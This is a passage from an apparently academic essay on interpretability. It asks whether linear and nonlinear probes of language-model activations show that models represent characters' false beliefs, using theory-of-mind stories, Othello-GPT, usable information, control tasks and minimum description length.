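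### From a model's own beliefs to the beliefs it attributes

A character's belief is a more complicated property than a part of speech. The closest thing to a standard for representing such a belief is in Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), but that paper is about a model's own beliefs. It looks for an internal state that marks statements as true or false and helps determine the output. To count as belief-like, the state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used as a belief would be, though it can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree.

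Accuracy means that the state marks most statements correctly on topics where the model can be expected to know the answer. When the model attributes beliefs to characters, the state should instead match what the characters believe, as measured by the protagonist label, in stories the model can be expected to follow.

The reason for requiring accuracy also has to change. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because a model's true beliefs should help explain its success. Here, correct attributions of belief to characters should help explain why the model predicts those characters well. Mistral is a difficult case because it answered only a third of the false-belief questions correctly. If it had an accurate state about Noor all along, that state explained very little of its answers about characters like her.

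A probe can also easily be accurate on a set of examples for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The original data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

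Coherence is meant to catch such failures, but it applies only partly to a character's beliefs. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a statement shouldn't change the result. But people can hold inconsistent beliefs, and if Noor does, a model that describes her correctly has to attribute those beliefs to her. The model's attributions still have to be coherent, so it shouldn't both attribute a belief to Noor and deny that she has it.

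Negation also works differently for beliefs. A statement that isn't true is false, but someone who doesn't believe a statement may have no opinion about it. A customer who has never thought about the pitcher believes neither that it contains oat milk nor that it doesn't. Rephrasing a statement can also change whether someone believes it. If Noor doesn't know that her coworker is the café owner's son, she can believe that her coworker is in the kitchen without believing that the owner's son is. A state about Noor's beliefs should distinguish the two statements, even though they describe the same fact. BigToM's pairs don't test any of this, because they involve two milks and a character who always has a view.

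Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects, so that a probe for beliefs about cities also works for beliefs about numbers. For attributed beliefs, it should also work across characters and across ways of forming beliefs, such as seeing, hearing from someone else and guessing. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this standard as partly practical, because a state that took a different form for every subject would be of little use for interpreting the model. A model could therefore fail the standard and still keep track of beliefs, using different forms for different subjects.

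The requirement about use differs the most between a model's own beliefs and its representations of a character's beliefs. If researchers altered a model's own belief that umbrellas keep people dry, its advice about going out in the rain should get worse. If they altered its state about Noor's belief, its predictions about Noor should change, but it should still answer correctly when asked what is in the pitcher. An edit that changed both answers would suggest that the state was about the milk. This requirement is stricter than having some effect on the output, and it partly answers Ramsey, because the effects must be those that a stand-in for Noor's belief would have.

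### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute before anyone probed a language model for beliefs. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity, often recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), to predict what a person is seeing or doing. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that many researchers rely on a false principle, which the three call the decoder's dictum: if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information.

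They also set out the best case for it. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to decode it. A neuron can plausibly read other neurons by taking a weighted sum of their activity, which is what a linear classifier does. Information that the classifier can extract is therefore in a form the brain could use. Some researchers build this into their definitions. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, call a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neurons' activities is enough to read it out.

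Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference in the data that helps them, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells encode the orientation of lines. Classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI recordings of V1, but the recordings seem too coarse to pick out the groups of cells that encode it. The classifiers may be using slight irregularities in how the scanner samples those cells, large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image. So even when the brain does represent the decoded property, the classifier may be relying on something other than that representation.

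The brain area that gives the best decoding isn't always the one that specialises in the decoded feature. V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells encode the direction of movement. But in one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, classifiers identified the direction correctly 86% of the time from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Poor decoding is also weak evidence that a representation is absent. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but classifiers couldn't decode it from fMRI recordings of the same areas.

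A better defence ties decoding to behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people's brains while they distinguished shapes, and could decode the shape's category from two areas. They could decode it from the lateral occipital complex only when the person answered correctly, but from the retinotopic cortex whether or not the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital complex guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but think it is not enough, because an area can carry information that correlates with the information the brain uses without being the source of that information.

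They prefer experiments in which the structure of brain activity is related to behaviour in the way a psychological model predicts. In two studies, for example, people responded faster to images whose brain patterns lay further from the classifier's boundary between categories, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts. Language models have no comparable reaction times, but they produce probabilities. If a probe's direction affects the model's answers, activations further along it should go with a higher probability for the corresponding answer.

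Some defenders of decoding do consider function. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) write that a pattern represents information if its function is to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. The disagreement is therefore more about how strongly decoding supports a claim about function than about whether function matters. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four further conceptual objections to such claims.

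The worry about coarse recordings does not apply to language models. A scanner measures blood flow across many neurons at once, whereas a probe takes as input the same activations that the model's later layers receive. The worry about greed remains, because a probe can still pick up information that the model doesn't use. But researchers can change any activation and run the model again, which gives them a great advantage over neuroscientists.

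### Whose mistake is it?

That advantage matters most for misrepresentation, the hardest of Harding's conditions to test here. False-belief stories make it easy to confuse a character's error with the model's. In the version in which Noor misses the swap, she falsely believes that the pitcher contains oat milk. A model that represents her as believing this is right about her. It misrepresents her belief only if it represents her as believing something else, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk. High accuracy on false-belief stories therefore shows that an activation can correspond to a character's false belief, but not that it can misrepresent what the character believes.

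One might look for the model's mistakes among the examples that the probe gets wrong. But when the probe's output doesn't match the label, there are at least two explanations. The model may have taken Noor to believe the wrong thing, and the probe may have read this correctly. Or the model may have been right, and the probe may have misread it. Suppose that the model is wrong about the character at a rate *m*, and that the probe independently misreads the model's state at a rate *p*. The probe's output is then wrong whenever exactly one of these errors occurs, so its overall error rate is

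$$m(1-p) + p(1-m)$$

The best protagonist probe in Mistral had an error rate of 21.7%. This could mean that Mistral's state was wrong in 21.7% of cases and the probe never misread it, that the state was always right and the probe misread it that often, or that each went wrong about 12% of the time. The error rate is also consistent with there being no state about Noor to misread.

Training makes the problem worse because the probe's labels are what Noor really believes. When the model gets her belief wrong in a training story, training still pushes the probe toward the right answer, which it may reach by using other information in the activation. The better the probe becomes at this, the less we can learn from its output about the model's mistakes.

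It can also be unclear what a state represents. GPT-3.5 often answered as if a character who could see popcorn through a transparent bag believed the "chocolate" label. If a state inside the model corresponded to that answer, it might have misrepresented the character's belief, or it might have correctly represented something simpler, the text of the label. These possibilities are harder to tell apart when the mistake is more regular. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's have trouble with such cases. If a state always responds to the same wrong thing, a theory that bases content on what a state responds to will tend to count it as correctly representing that thing. Occasional mistakes, in stories much like those the model gets right, are therefore better evidence of misrepresentation than a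 mistake it always makes.

An experiment to find them could start by adding a third milk to Noor's story. Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, a trainee who misread the carton believes it contains soy milk, and it actually contains almond milk. With only two milks, a model that gets Noor's false belief wrong has to pick the milk that is in the pitcher, so a probe whose output matches the error could just be detecting what the pitcher contains. With three, the model can confuse Noor with the trainee and answer soy milk, which is neither in the pitcher nor what Noor believes is there.

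1. Researchers would ask the model several differently worded questions about each story, including some whose answers don't name a milk. One could be whether Noor would warn a customer with a soy allergy about the drink. She would if she believed it contained soy.
2. They would train a three-way probe only on stories in which the model answers all the questions about Noor correctly. The probe would then have little opportunity to learn to compensate for the model's mistakes. They would take the activations at the end of the story, before any question, so that the probe couldn't simply read an answer the model was about to give.
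3. Without further training, they would apply the probe to stories in which the model consistently answers as if Noor believed what the trainee believes. An output of "soy" would suggest that the model has a state that is wrong about Noor. An output of "oat" would suggest that the right information was there and the error arose later. If the outputs were scattered, the model might have no stable state about her, or the probe might not work on these stories.
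4. Where the output was "soy", they would change the activation until probes for Noor's belief gave "oat", while probes for the trainee's belief and the real contents of the pitcher stayed the same. If the model no longer expected Noor to warn the customer, but still gave the right answers about the trainee and the pitcher, Harding's test would count the original state as a misrepresentation. An arbitrary change of the same size should not have the same effect.

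The experiment needs a model that makes enough such mistakes without being confused by the stories in general. It also uses the model's answers to select the training stories, and because a right answer can be a lucky guess, it needs several questions. Researchers could replace the last step with an interchange intervention, copying in the activation from a story in which Noor's belief is different, but Harding points out that this assumes the copied activation represents its own story correctly. That is reasonable if the model answers questions about that story correctly, but it is the kind of assumption the experiment is meant to test.

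### The case for asking less

Some philosophers would say that these requirements for representation are too demanding. If researchers can reliably decode a character's belief from a model's activations, and changing those activations changes the model's predictions about the character in the right way, these philosophers may think nothing more is needed to show that the model represents the belief. Despite their doubts about decoding, Ritchie and colleagues also assume an undemanding notion of representation, on which a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. They set no separate condition about error.

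*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's condition. Harding adopts it because correct representations explain a system's successes and misrepresentations explain its failures. The 2025 paper replies that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success at a task. For example, a sailor can navigate by the stars using a picture of the sky that puts the Earth at the centre. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. On Harding's account, showing that a model represents Noor's belief when judging statements about milk would not show that it does so when writing the rest of her story.

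Herrmann and Levinstein reach a similar position by a different argument. They call a separate misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, because any state that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly. By the same reasoning, a state that marks what Noor believes could get her belief wrong, so the ability to misrepresent doesn't need to be a further requirement.

This argument is sound given the definition, but it assumes that the state is about what Noor believes, which is the point in dispute. Showing that the state carries information and that the model uses it doesn't settle this. A model that chose the milk by checking the last sentence for the word "not" would pass both tests wherever this rule matched her belief. Those who favour the lighter notion can answer that researchers should then vary the stories so that the rule and her belief give different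 answers, and they are right that this requires no special theory of representation. But the rule would then give the wrong answer about Noor, and researchers would have to decide whether the model had made a mistake about her belief or had never been tracking it.

A sensible standard is that the activations carry information about the character's belief itself, not just about whatever usually accompanies it, and that the model uses this information to predict the character's behavior without confusing the belief with the facts. An observed misrepresentation would be especially good evidence that a state meets this standard, but a state could also meet it in a model that never made a mistake about Noor.

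## Why the probe is linear and what linearity shows

Most researchers who probe an activation for Noor's belief use a linear classifier, one of the weakest available, although the most powerful one would seem better for finding out how much the activation contains about that belief. Their choice bears on the argument's second premise, that the model and not the probe arrived at the label. The reason is clearest if we start with an objection to probing as a whole.

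### The text already settles the label

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way of estimating how much information an activation carries about a label. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what such an estimate can reveal. It states that computing on data never adds information about anything else. A model computes its activation *x* from the text *t* alone, so for any label *y*

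$$I(y;x) \leq I(y;t)$$

Anyone who reads Noor's story to the end can work out whether she believes the statement. The text therefore contains the full one bit of information in the protagonist label, and no model's activations can contain more about it.

The vector probably doesn't contain less information than the text, either. Pimentel and colleagues argue that two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same vector, because there are vastly more possible vectors than texts. (They ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers.) If every text has its own vector, a large enough lookup table could match the vector to its text, and the text to Noor's belief.

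Once the first layer's attention heads have mixed a trace of the earlier words into the last token's vector, that vector can contain the full bit of information about Noor's belief, and later layers can't add to it. This is also true of a network with random weights, so an experiment that showed only that layer 10 of Mistral contains information about Noor's belief would show nothing specific to Mistral.

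Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe with the best score, however complex it is, because any probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information and the best probe gives the tightest bound. They see no point in asking whether a probe found the answer or learned to compute it, since information theory doesn't distinguish the two.

Their own experiment suggests that this account is incomplete. They compared how well parts of speech in eleven languages could be identified from BERT's vectors and from those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information, because they identify both the word and its context. But the estimates of that information were higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT's vectors and 0.23 with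 fastText's. The estimates must therefore partly reflect how hard it was to learn to extract the information from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues end by urging researchers to define this "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information, starting from the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the enemy's plans in principle, since someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. They are nearly useless to everyone else until someone deciphers them.

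Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set 𝒱 of permitted ways of making predictions. Each member *f* of the set takes an activation *x* and assigns a probability to each possible label. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member can achieve, and the usable information, or 𝒱-information, is the amount by which seeing *x* reduces it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid x) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

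$$I_{\mathcal V}(x \to y) = H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid x)$$

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor receives no activation. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the result is ordinary information. If 𝒱 contains only linear probes, the result is the information the best linear probe could extract.

Noor's four pairs show how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose an activation has only two components. The first, *s*, is +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't. The second, *a*, is +1 if the statement is about almond milk and −1 if it is about oat milk.

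| End of the story | Statement | *s* | *a* | Protagonist label | *s* × *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | +1 | +1 | True | +1 |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | +1 | −1 | False | −1 |
| Noor does not see the swap | Almond milk | −1 | +1 | False | −1 |
| Noor does not see the swap | Oat milk | −1 | −1 | True | +1 |

The two components determine the label, so the activation carries one bit of ordinary information about it. A linear probe computes *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*a* + *b*, which must be positive in the two true rows and negative in the two false rows to classify them correctly. But the two totals add up to 2*b* in both cases, so no weights can satisfy both conditions. The lowest loss comes from setting *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* to zero, which gives every row a probability of one half. That loss is one bit, the same as without the activation, so a linear probe can use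 none of the information.

Suppose the next layer multiplies the two components and stores the result as a third. A probe that gives this component a weight of 2.2 and ignores the others assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right label in every row. Its loss is 0.15 bits, so at least 0.85 bits are usable, and larger weights bring this figure arbitrarily close to one bit. If the third component had the right sign in only four of five cases, 0.28 bits would be usable.

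The ordinary information is one bit before and after the multiplication, but the usable information rises from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues emphasise that computation can create usable information in this way, although the data-processing inequality rules this out for ordinary information. A model's layers can therefore increase the usable information, and a linear probe can detect whether they have. The probe can't multiply the two facts, so if it gets the protagonist label right on new stories, the activation must already contain something that can serve in place of the product.

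The probe's accuracy on Mistral's best protagonist head, 78.3%, is more likely to come from some version of the combined fact in the head's activation than from a linear rule applied to the two separate facts. Such a rule can get three of the four rows right, for example by answering "true" only when Noor sees the swap and the statement is about almond milk, and its accuracy would be 75%, not far below the probe's. But any linear rule that gets three rows right is perfect on one ending and no better than chance on the other, whereas the probe did nearly as well on false-belief stories as on true-belief ones. Training also doesn't favor such a rule, because without the product the loss is lowest when the probe's output is one half in every row. Even if the activation contains the combined fact, it could be one of many combinations that a large network produces but doesn't use.

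### Why linear readers in particular

How much information is usable depends on the classifier extracting it, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also stresses. A label that a linear probe cannot decode may be easy to decode with a slightly stronger one. Without some reason to choose linear probes, their scores would only measure what an arbitrary set of classifiers can decode.

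The probe is linear because of how transformers work. It computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's components, and the attention heads and neurons in each layer also begin by computing such sums, using learned weights. If some set of weights separates the statements Noor believes from those she doesn't, a neuron in the next layer could have the same weights and respond to her belief directly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) makes this point and adds that a model couldn't do this in a single step if the feature were in nonlinear form.

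Zhu and colleagues probed attention heads, whose activations the model multiplies by another matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so a label that is readable in a head's activation will normally still be readable in what the head contributes. But other heads also add to the same stream, which can make the label unreadable there.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally store features (properties of the input) as directions in activation space, which would let a linear probe read them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that two new papers used the term in 2022 and 447 did in 2025. Many of them assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The strong version is that networks represent all features linearly, and the weak version is that they represent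 some features linearly. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't represented linearly doesn't rule out that others are.

Lee and colleagues propose to replace both with claims about one feature in one place. A researcher has to specify the model, the location, the feature, the set of examples and the error she will tolerate. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear map stays within that error. In Mistral's best head, the protagonist label is linearly represented on the BigToM stories if the researcher tolerates an error rate of 25%, but not if she tolerates only 20%. This definition makes the claim testable, but "represented" then means much less than it does in the philosophical debate. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that the model uses a feature as a separate one, which needs an intervention to support it.

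Even if a model stores a feature as a direction, a linear probe may not read it accurately. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider activations that are sums of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If there are more features than components, the directions can't all be at right angles, so a probe for one feature also responds a little to others. This interference can add up as more features are active at once. Earlier work on compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements, had shown that a nonlinear method can recover the features when the number of components grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear probe needs the number of components to grow roughly with the square of the number of active features. Leaving aside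 logarithmic factors, ten times as many active features would require about ten times as many components for the nonlinear method and about a hundred times as many for the linear probe.

A model could therefore store a feature as a direction that no linear probe can read accurately. When a linear probe does work, its weights may point in a different direction from the one the model adds to the residual stream when the feature is present, because the probe also has to avoid responding to other features.

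### Black and white, mine and yours

The argument from architecture supports only the claim that the next layer *could* read Noor's belief, not that it does. A linear probe can pick out something that no later layer uses, just as a complex probe can, although Belinkov notes that researchers have often thought of linear probes as revealing the features a model uses and of complex probes as the risky ones. A model can also use a variable that a linear probe fails to find. The best-known example is a small transformer that plays the board game Othello.

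Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move turns over any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the board or the rules. The trained model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases.

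Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than the lowest error rate of 26.7% on a copy of the network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. On the random network, the same kind of probe was still wrong about a quarter of the time, so the probe couldn't have been computing the board from the moves by itself. When the researchers edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed to a different disc on some square, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The model evidently used the board, and seemed to store it in a form that linear probes couldn't read.

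A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code in the same network by changing only the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by whether it was black or white.

| Labels for each square | Probe | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
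| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The reason is the same as in Noor's table. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Its colour is thus a product of two facts, and a linear probe can't multiply them. The relative labels suit the model because the same rules apply to both players. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's moves by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations. Measured against the altered board, its predictions of legal moves contained an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and Llama-2, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of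 the board.

Whether a linear probe succeeds depends partly on how the experimenter labels the variable. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. In their example, a hypothetical network that computes gravitational force has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. Since the law of gravity uses the square, the second description may be more natural for the network.

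In belief experiments, the protagonist label records whether a statement is true according to Noor. A model might instead represent what is in the pitcher and, separately, whether Noor is up to date. Linear probes would then find both facts easily but not find the protagonist label at all, just as they missed black and white. Such a model could still answer questions about her if a later layer combined the two facts. It would be odd to say that the model had no information about her belief, though it would have no single state for the belief until that later layer. Because no list of candidate labels is complete, a failed probe can't rule out a linear code for a label nobody has tried.

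Othello-GPT also illustrates that a model may not rely on a readable and useful variable for every prediction. Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts suffice when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, so the model continued to use it, perhaps along with other ways of finding legal moves.

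### The belief probe with a hidden layer

Zhu and colleagues' belief probe became more accurate when they gave it a hidden layer of 256 units, and they inferred that some of Mistral's heads use a more complex code. Othello-GPT shows that they could be right, since the nonlinear probe used on that model had found a real representation of the board.

But a hidden layer can also do the multiplication that a linear probe can't, and it needs only two units. One computes *s* + *a* and the other −*s* − *a*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their outputs add up to 2 when *s* and *a* are the same and to 0 when they differ, which gives the protagonist label. A probe with 256 units has more than enough for this, and it can also memorise its training examples more easily than a linear probe can. A head that contained only the two separate facts could therefore get a high score, even though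 it was the probe that combined them.

Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't decide between these readings, but some simple comparisons could help:

- Researchers could train linear probes on the same head for each ingredient, namely whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true in the story. If both succeed where the linear protagonist probe fails, the hidden layer is probably combining them.
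- They could run the hidden-layer probe on a copy of Mistral with random weights, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. If it improved just as much there, the improvement would say little about what Mistral had learned.

The result has some value even on the less favourable reading. The neurons in a transformer's layers also form a network with a hidden layer, so they could perform the same multiplication. A hidden-layer probe therefore gives a rough idea of what the model could compute with one more step, while a linear probe tests for what it has already computed. The second premise of the argument is about what the model has already computed, so a gain from the hidden layer can't support it in the way a linear score does.

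### Circles, spirals and failed probes

By 2026 there was a good deal of evidence that language models don't store everything along single directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that many features are close to linear. Lee and colleagues' survey collects the main counterexamples. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral-7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models, including Llama 3 8B, arrange the numbers in two-digit additions in a spiral.

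A linear probe can recover many labels from a feature with one of these multidimensional shapes, but not every label. If the seven days of the week lie in order on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the rest, so a linear probe could identify Mondays. No straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, so a linear probe for that label would fail, even though the activations determine the answer and the model might be able to give it.

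How often a relation appears in the training text may also affect whether a model represents it linearly. Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for a linear map from a model's activation for a subject to its activation for a related object. They tended to find one for relations whose members often occur together in that text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found a similar difference even between relations that the model had learned well.

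None of the belief experiments looked for circles or other shapes, and their labels have only two values, so nobody knows what form a model's information about beliefs takes beyond what a linear probe can pick up. This matters most for weak results, such as those in Bortoletto and colleagues' study, where linear probes on Pythia-12B reached only about 60% on the protagonist label. Perhaps the model hardly tracks what characters believe. It could also keep the facts of the story separate from what the character saw, or combine them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes for the oracle label were close to perfect, so the model's activations do contain information about the facts of the story. A linear probe for whether the character saw the event would test whether they contain that information too.

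## Control tasks and whether the probe learned the task itself

A linear probe can't multiply two facts, so it can't compute Noor's belief from "she saw the swap" and "the statement is about almond milk" alone. But it may have thousands of weights, and it can use them to get its training examples right by memorising accidental features of each one. If a probe's score came from this memorisation, the argument's second premise would be false, because the probe, not the model, would have computed the label.

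Researchers usually guard against a probe memorising its training examples by testing it on held-out ones. This works only if what the probe memorised doesn't help it on the test, which depends on what the training and test examples share.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965, Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit. Take *N* points in a space of *d* dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which can be done in 2^*N* ways. The classifier fits a labelling if some choice of weights and bias puts all the points with one label on one side of a boundary and all the others on the other side. Suppose the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on as far as the dimension allows. The classifier can then fit

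$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

labellings.

Suppose the activations for Noor's four pairs have only two components, *s* (whether she sees the swap) and *a* (which milk the statement names). The pairs are then the corners of a square. There are 16 ways to label four points, and by the formula, a linear probe can fit 14 of them. The other two are the protagonist label and its reverse.

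If we add a third component with an arbitrary value for each pair, and the four points no longer lie in one plane, the formula gives all 16 labellings, so the probe can get the protagonist label right on all four pairs. It does this using a component unrelated to Noor's belief. In the next story, that component would have different arbitrary values, and the probe would do no better than chance.

More generally, a linear probe on activations with *d* components can fit every labelling of up to *d* + 1 points. Activations in Llama-2-7B's residual stream have 4,096 components, so a probe trained on 600 of BigToM's 800 pairs can fit all 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings. Even with 8,194 examples, it could fit half of all labellings.

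Zhu and colleagues' probes are much smaller, because each of Mistral's attention heads has only 128 components. Such a probe can fit any labelling of 129 examples, half of the labellings of 258, and fewer than one in a trillion of the labellings of 400. With several hundred training pairs, it would be unlikely to fit arbitrary labels.

In practice, large probes are somewhat more limited than the formula suggests. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so fitting an arbitrary labelling can take very large weights. Bortoletto and colleagues penalized large weights when training their probes, which makes such labellings harder to fit, but the probes still overfit in the early layers.

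Cover's result applies only to the examples the classifier is fitted to. Memorised labels don't help with new examples that have nothing in common with the old ones, but cases where the two do have something in common are difficult.

### Random labels that stay the same

In many language tasks, the same words turn up in both the training and the test sentences. "The" is almost always a determiner, so a probe that recognises "the" and remembers its part of speech will do well on new sentences, even if the model has done no grammatical analysis. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far such memorising can take a probe:

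1. They started with a real task, labelling each word in a collection of hand-annotated English text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, which they call a word type, they drew one of the 45 tags at random. Common tags were more likely to come up than rare ones.
3. They gave every occurrence of the word that tag, regardless of context, in the training and test sentences alike. If "dog" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, it counted as a past-tense verb everywhere.
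4. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags.

This second task is the control task. The language model can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise the tag that goes with it. Because each word's tag stays the same, a probe that has memorised the tag for "dog" also labels it correctly in new sentences. The probe's highest expected score is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus a few correct guesses on the rest.

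Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

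Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Taken alone, this probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags gives little reason to credit ELMo, since the probe does nearly as well on random tags, which ELMo can't contain. For the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scores slightly higher on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

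The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, getting 71.2% right although no rule connects them to the words. Choosing a linear probe is therefore not enough to establish the second premise.

Dropout, a popular remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the input during training, didn't reliably help. It slightly lowered selectivity in the probe with 1,000 hidden units. For part-of-speech tags, shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer sentences worked better. A probe needs fewer examples to learn a general pattern than to learn a long list of words one by one.

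### What selectivity leaves open

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. The linear probe uses the same activations as the larger probes and predicts the real tags equally well, so there is good evidence that the tags are easy to read from ELMo, despite the larger probes' poor selectivity.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. With a linear probe, accuracy on the real tags is 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second, but selectivity is 26.0 and 31.4 respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may account for its small lead in accuracy. The first layer therefore seems to represent parts of speech better if judged by accuracy, but worse if judged by selectivity. Researchers who compared Mistral's heads on both measures could find the same conflict.

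There is also no agreed level at which a probe counts as selective, and a probe's selectivity changes with how it is set up. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's weights to ten underlying dimensions, its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0 while its accuracy hardly changed.

High selectivity rules out only that the probe learned the labels item by item. A probe that relied on the word "not" in Noor's story could also be highly selective, because random labels have no more to do with that word than with her belief. High selectivity is therefore sometimes given too much weight. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says it indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

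### Other baselines

One alternative to selectivity measures how much data a probe needs. Barez and colleagues recommend considering the minimum description length, which Voita and Titov introduced to probing in 2020. Suppose that someone who has the labels wants to send them to a colleague who has only the activations. She sends the first block of labels as they are, at one bit each. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain after every block. If *n*₁ is the size of the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks, the total length in bits is

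$$L = n_1 + \sum_{i \geq 1}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } i+1} -\log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

In an example with invented figures, 600 story–statement pairs are split into blocks of 75, 75, 150 and 300. Labels in the first block take 1 bit each, and those in the later blocks take 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 bits each. The message is then 75 + 60 + 90 + 150 = 375 bits long, compared with 600 bits without a probe. A probe that only memorised would not shorten the message, because each new block would contain stories it had never seen. Probes that find a pattern from few examples give shorter messages, so the measure is well suited to a benchmark with only 200 templates. The result depends on the order of the blocks, so researchers would have to average over several orders.

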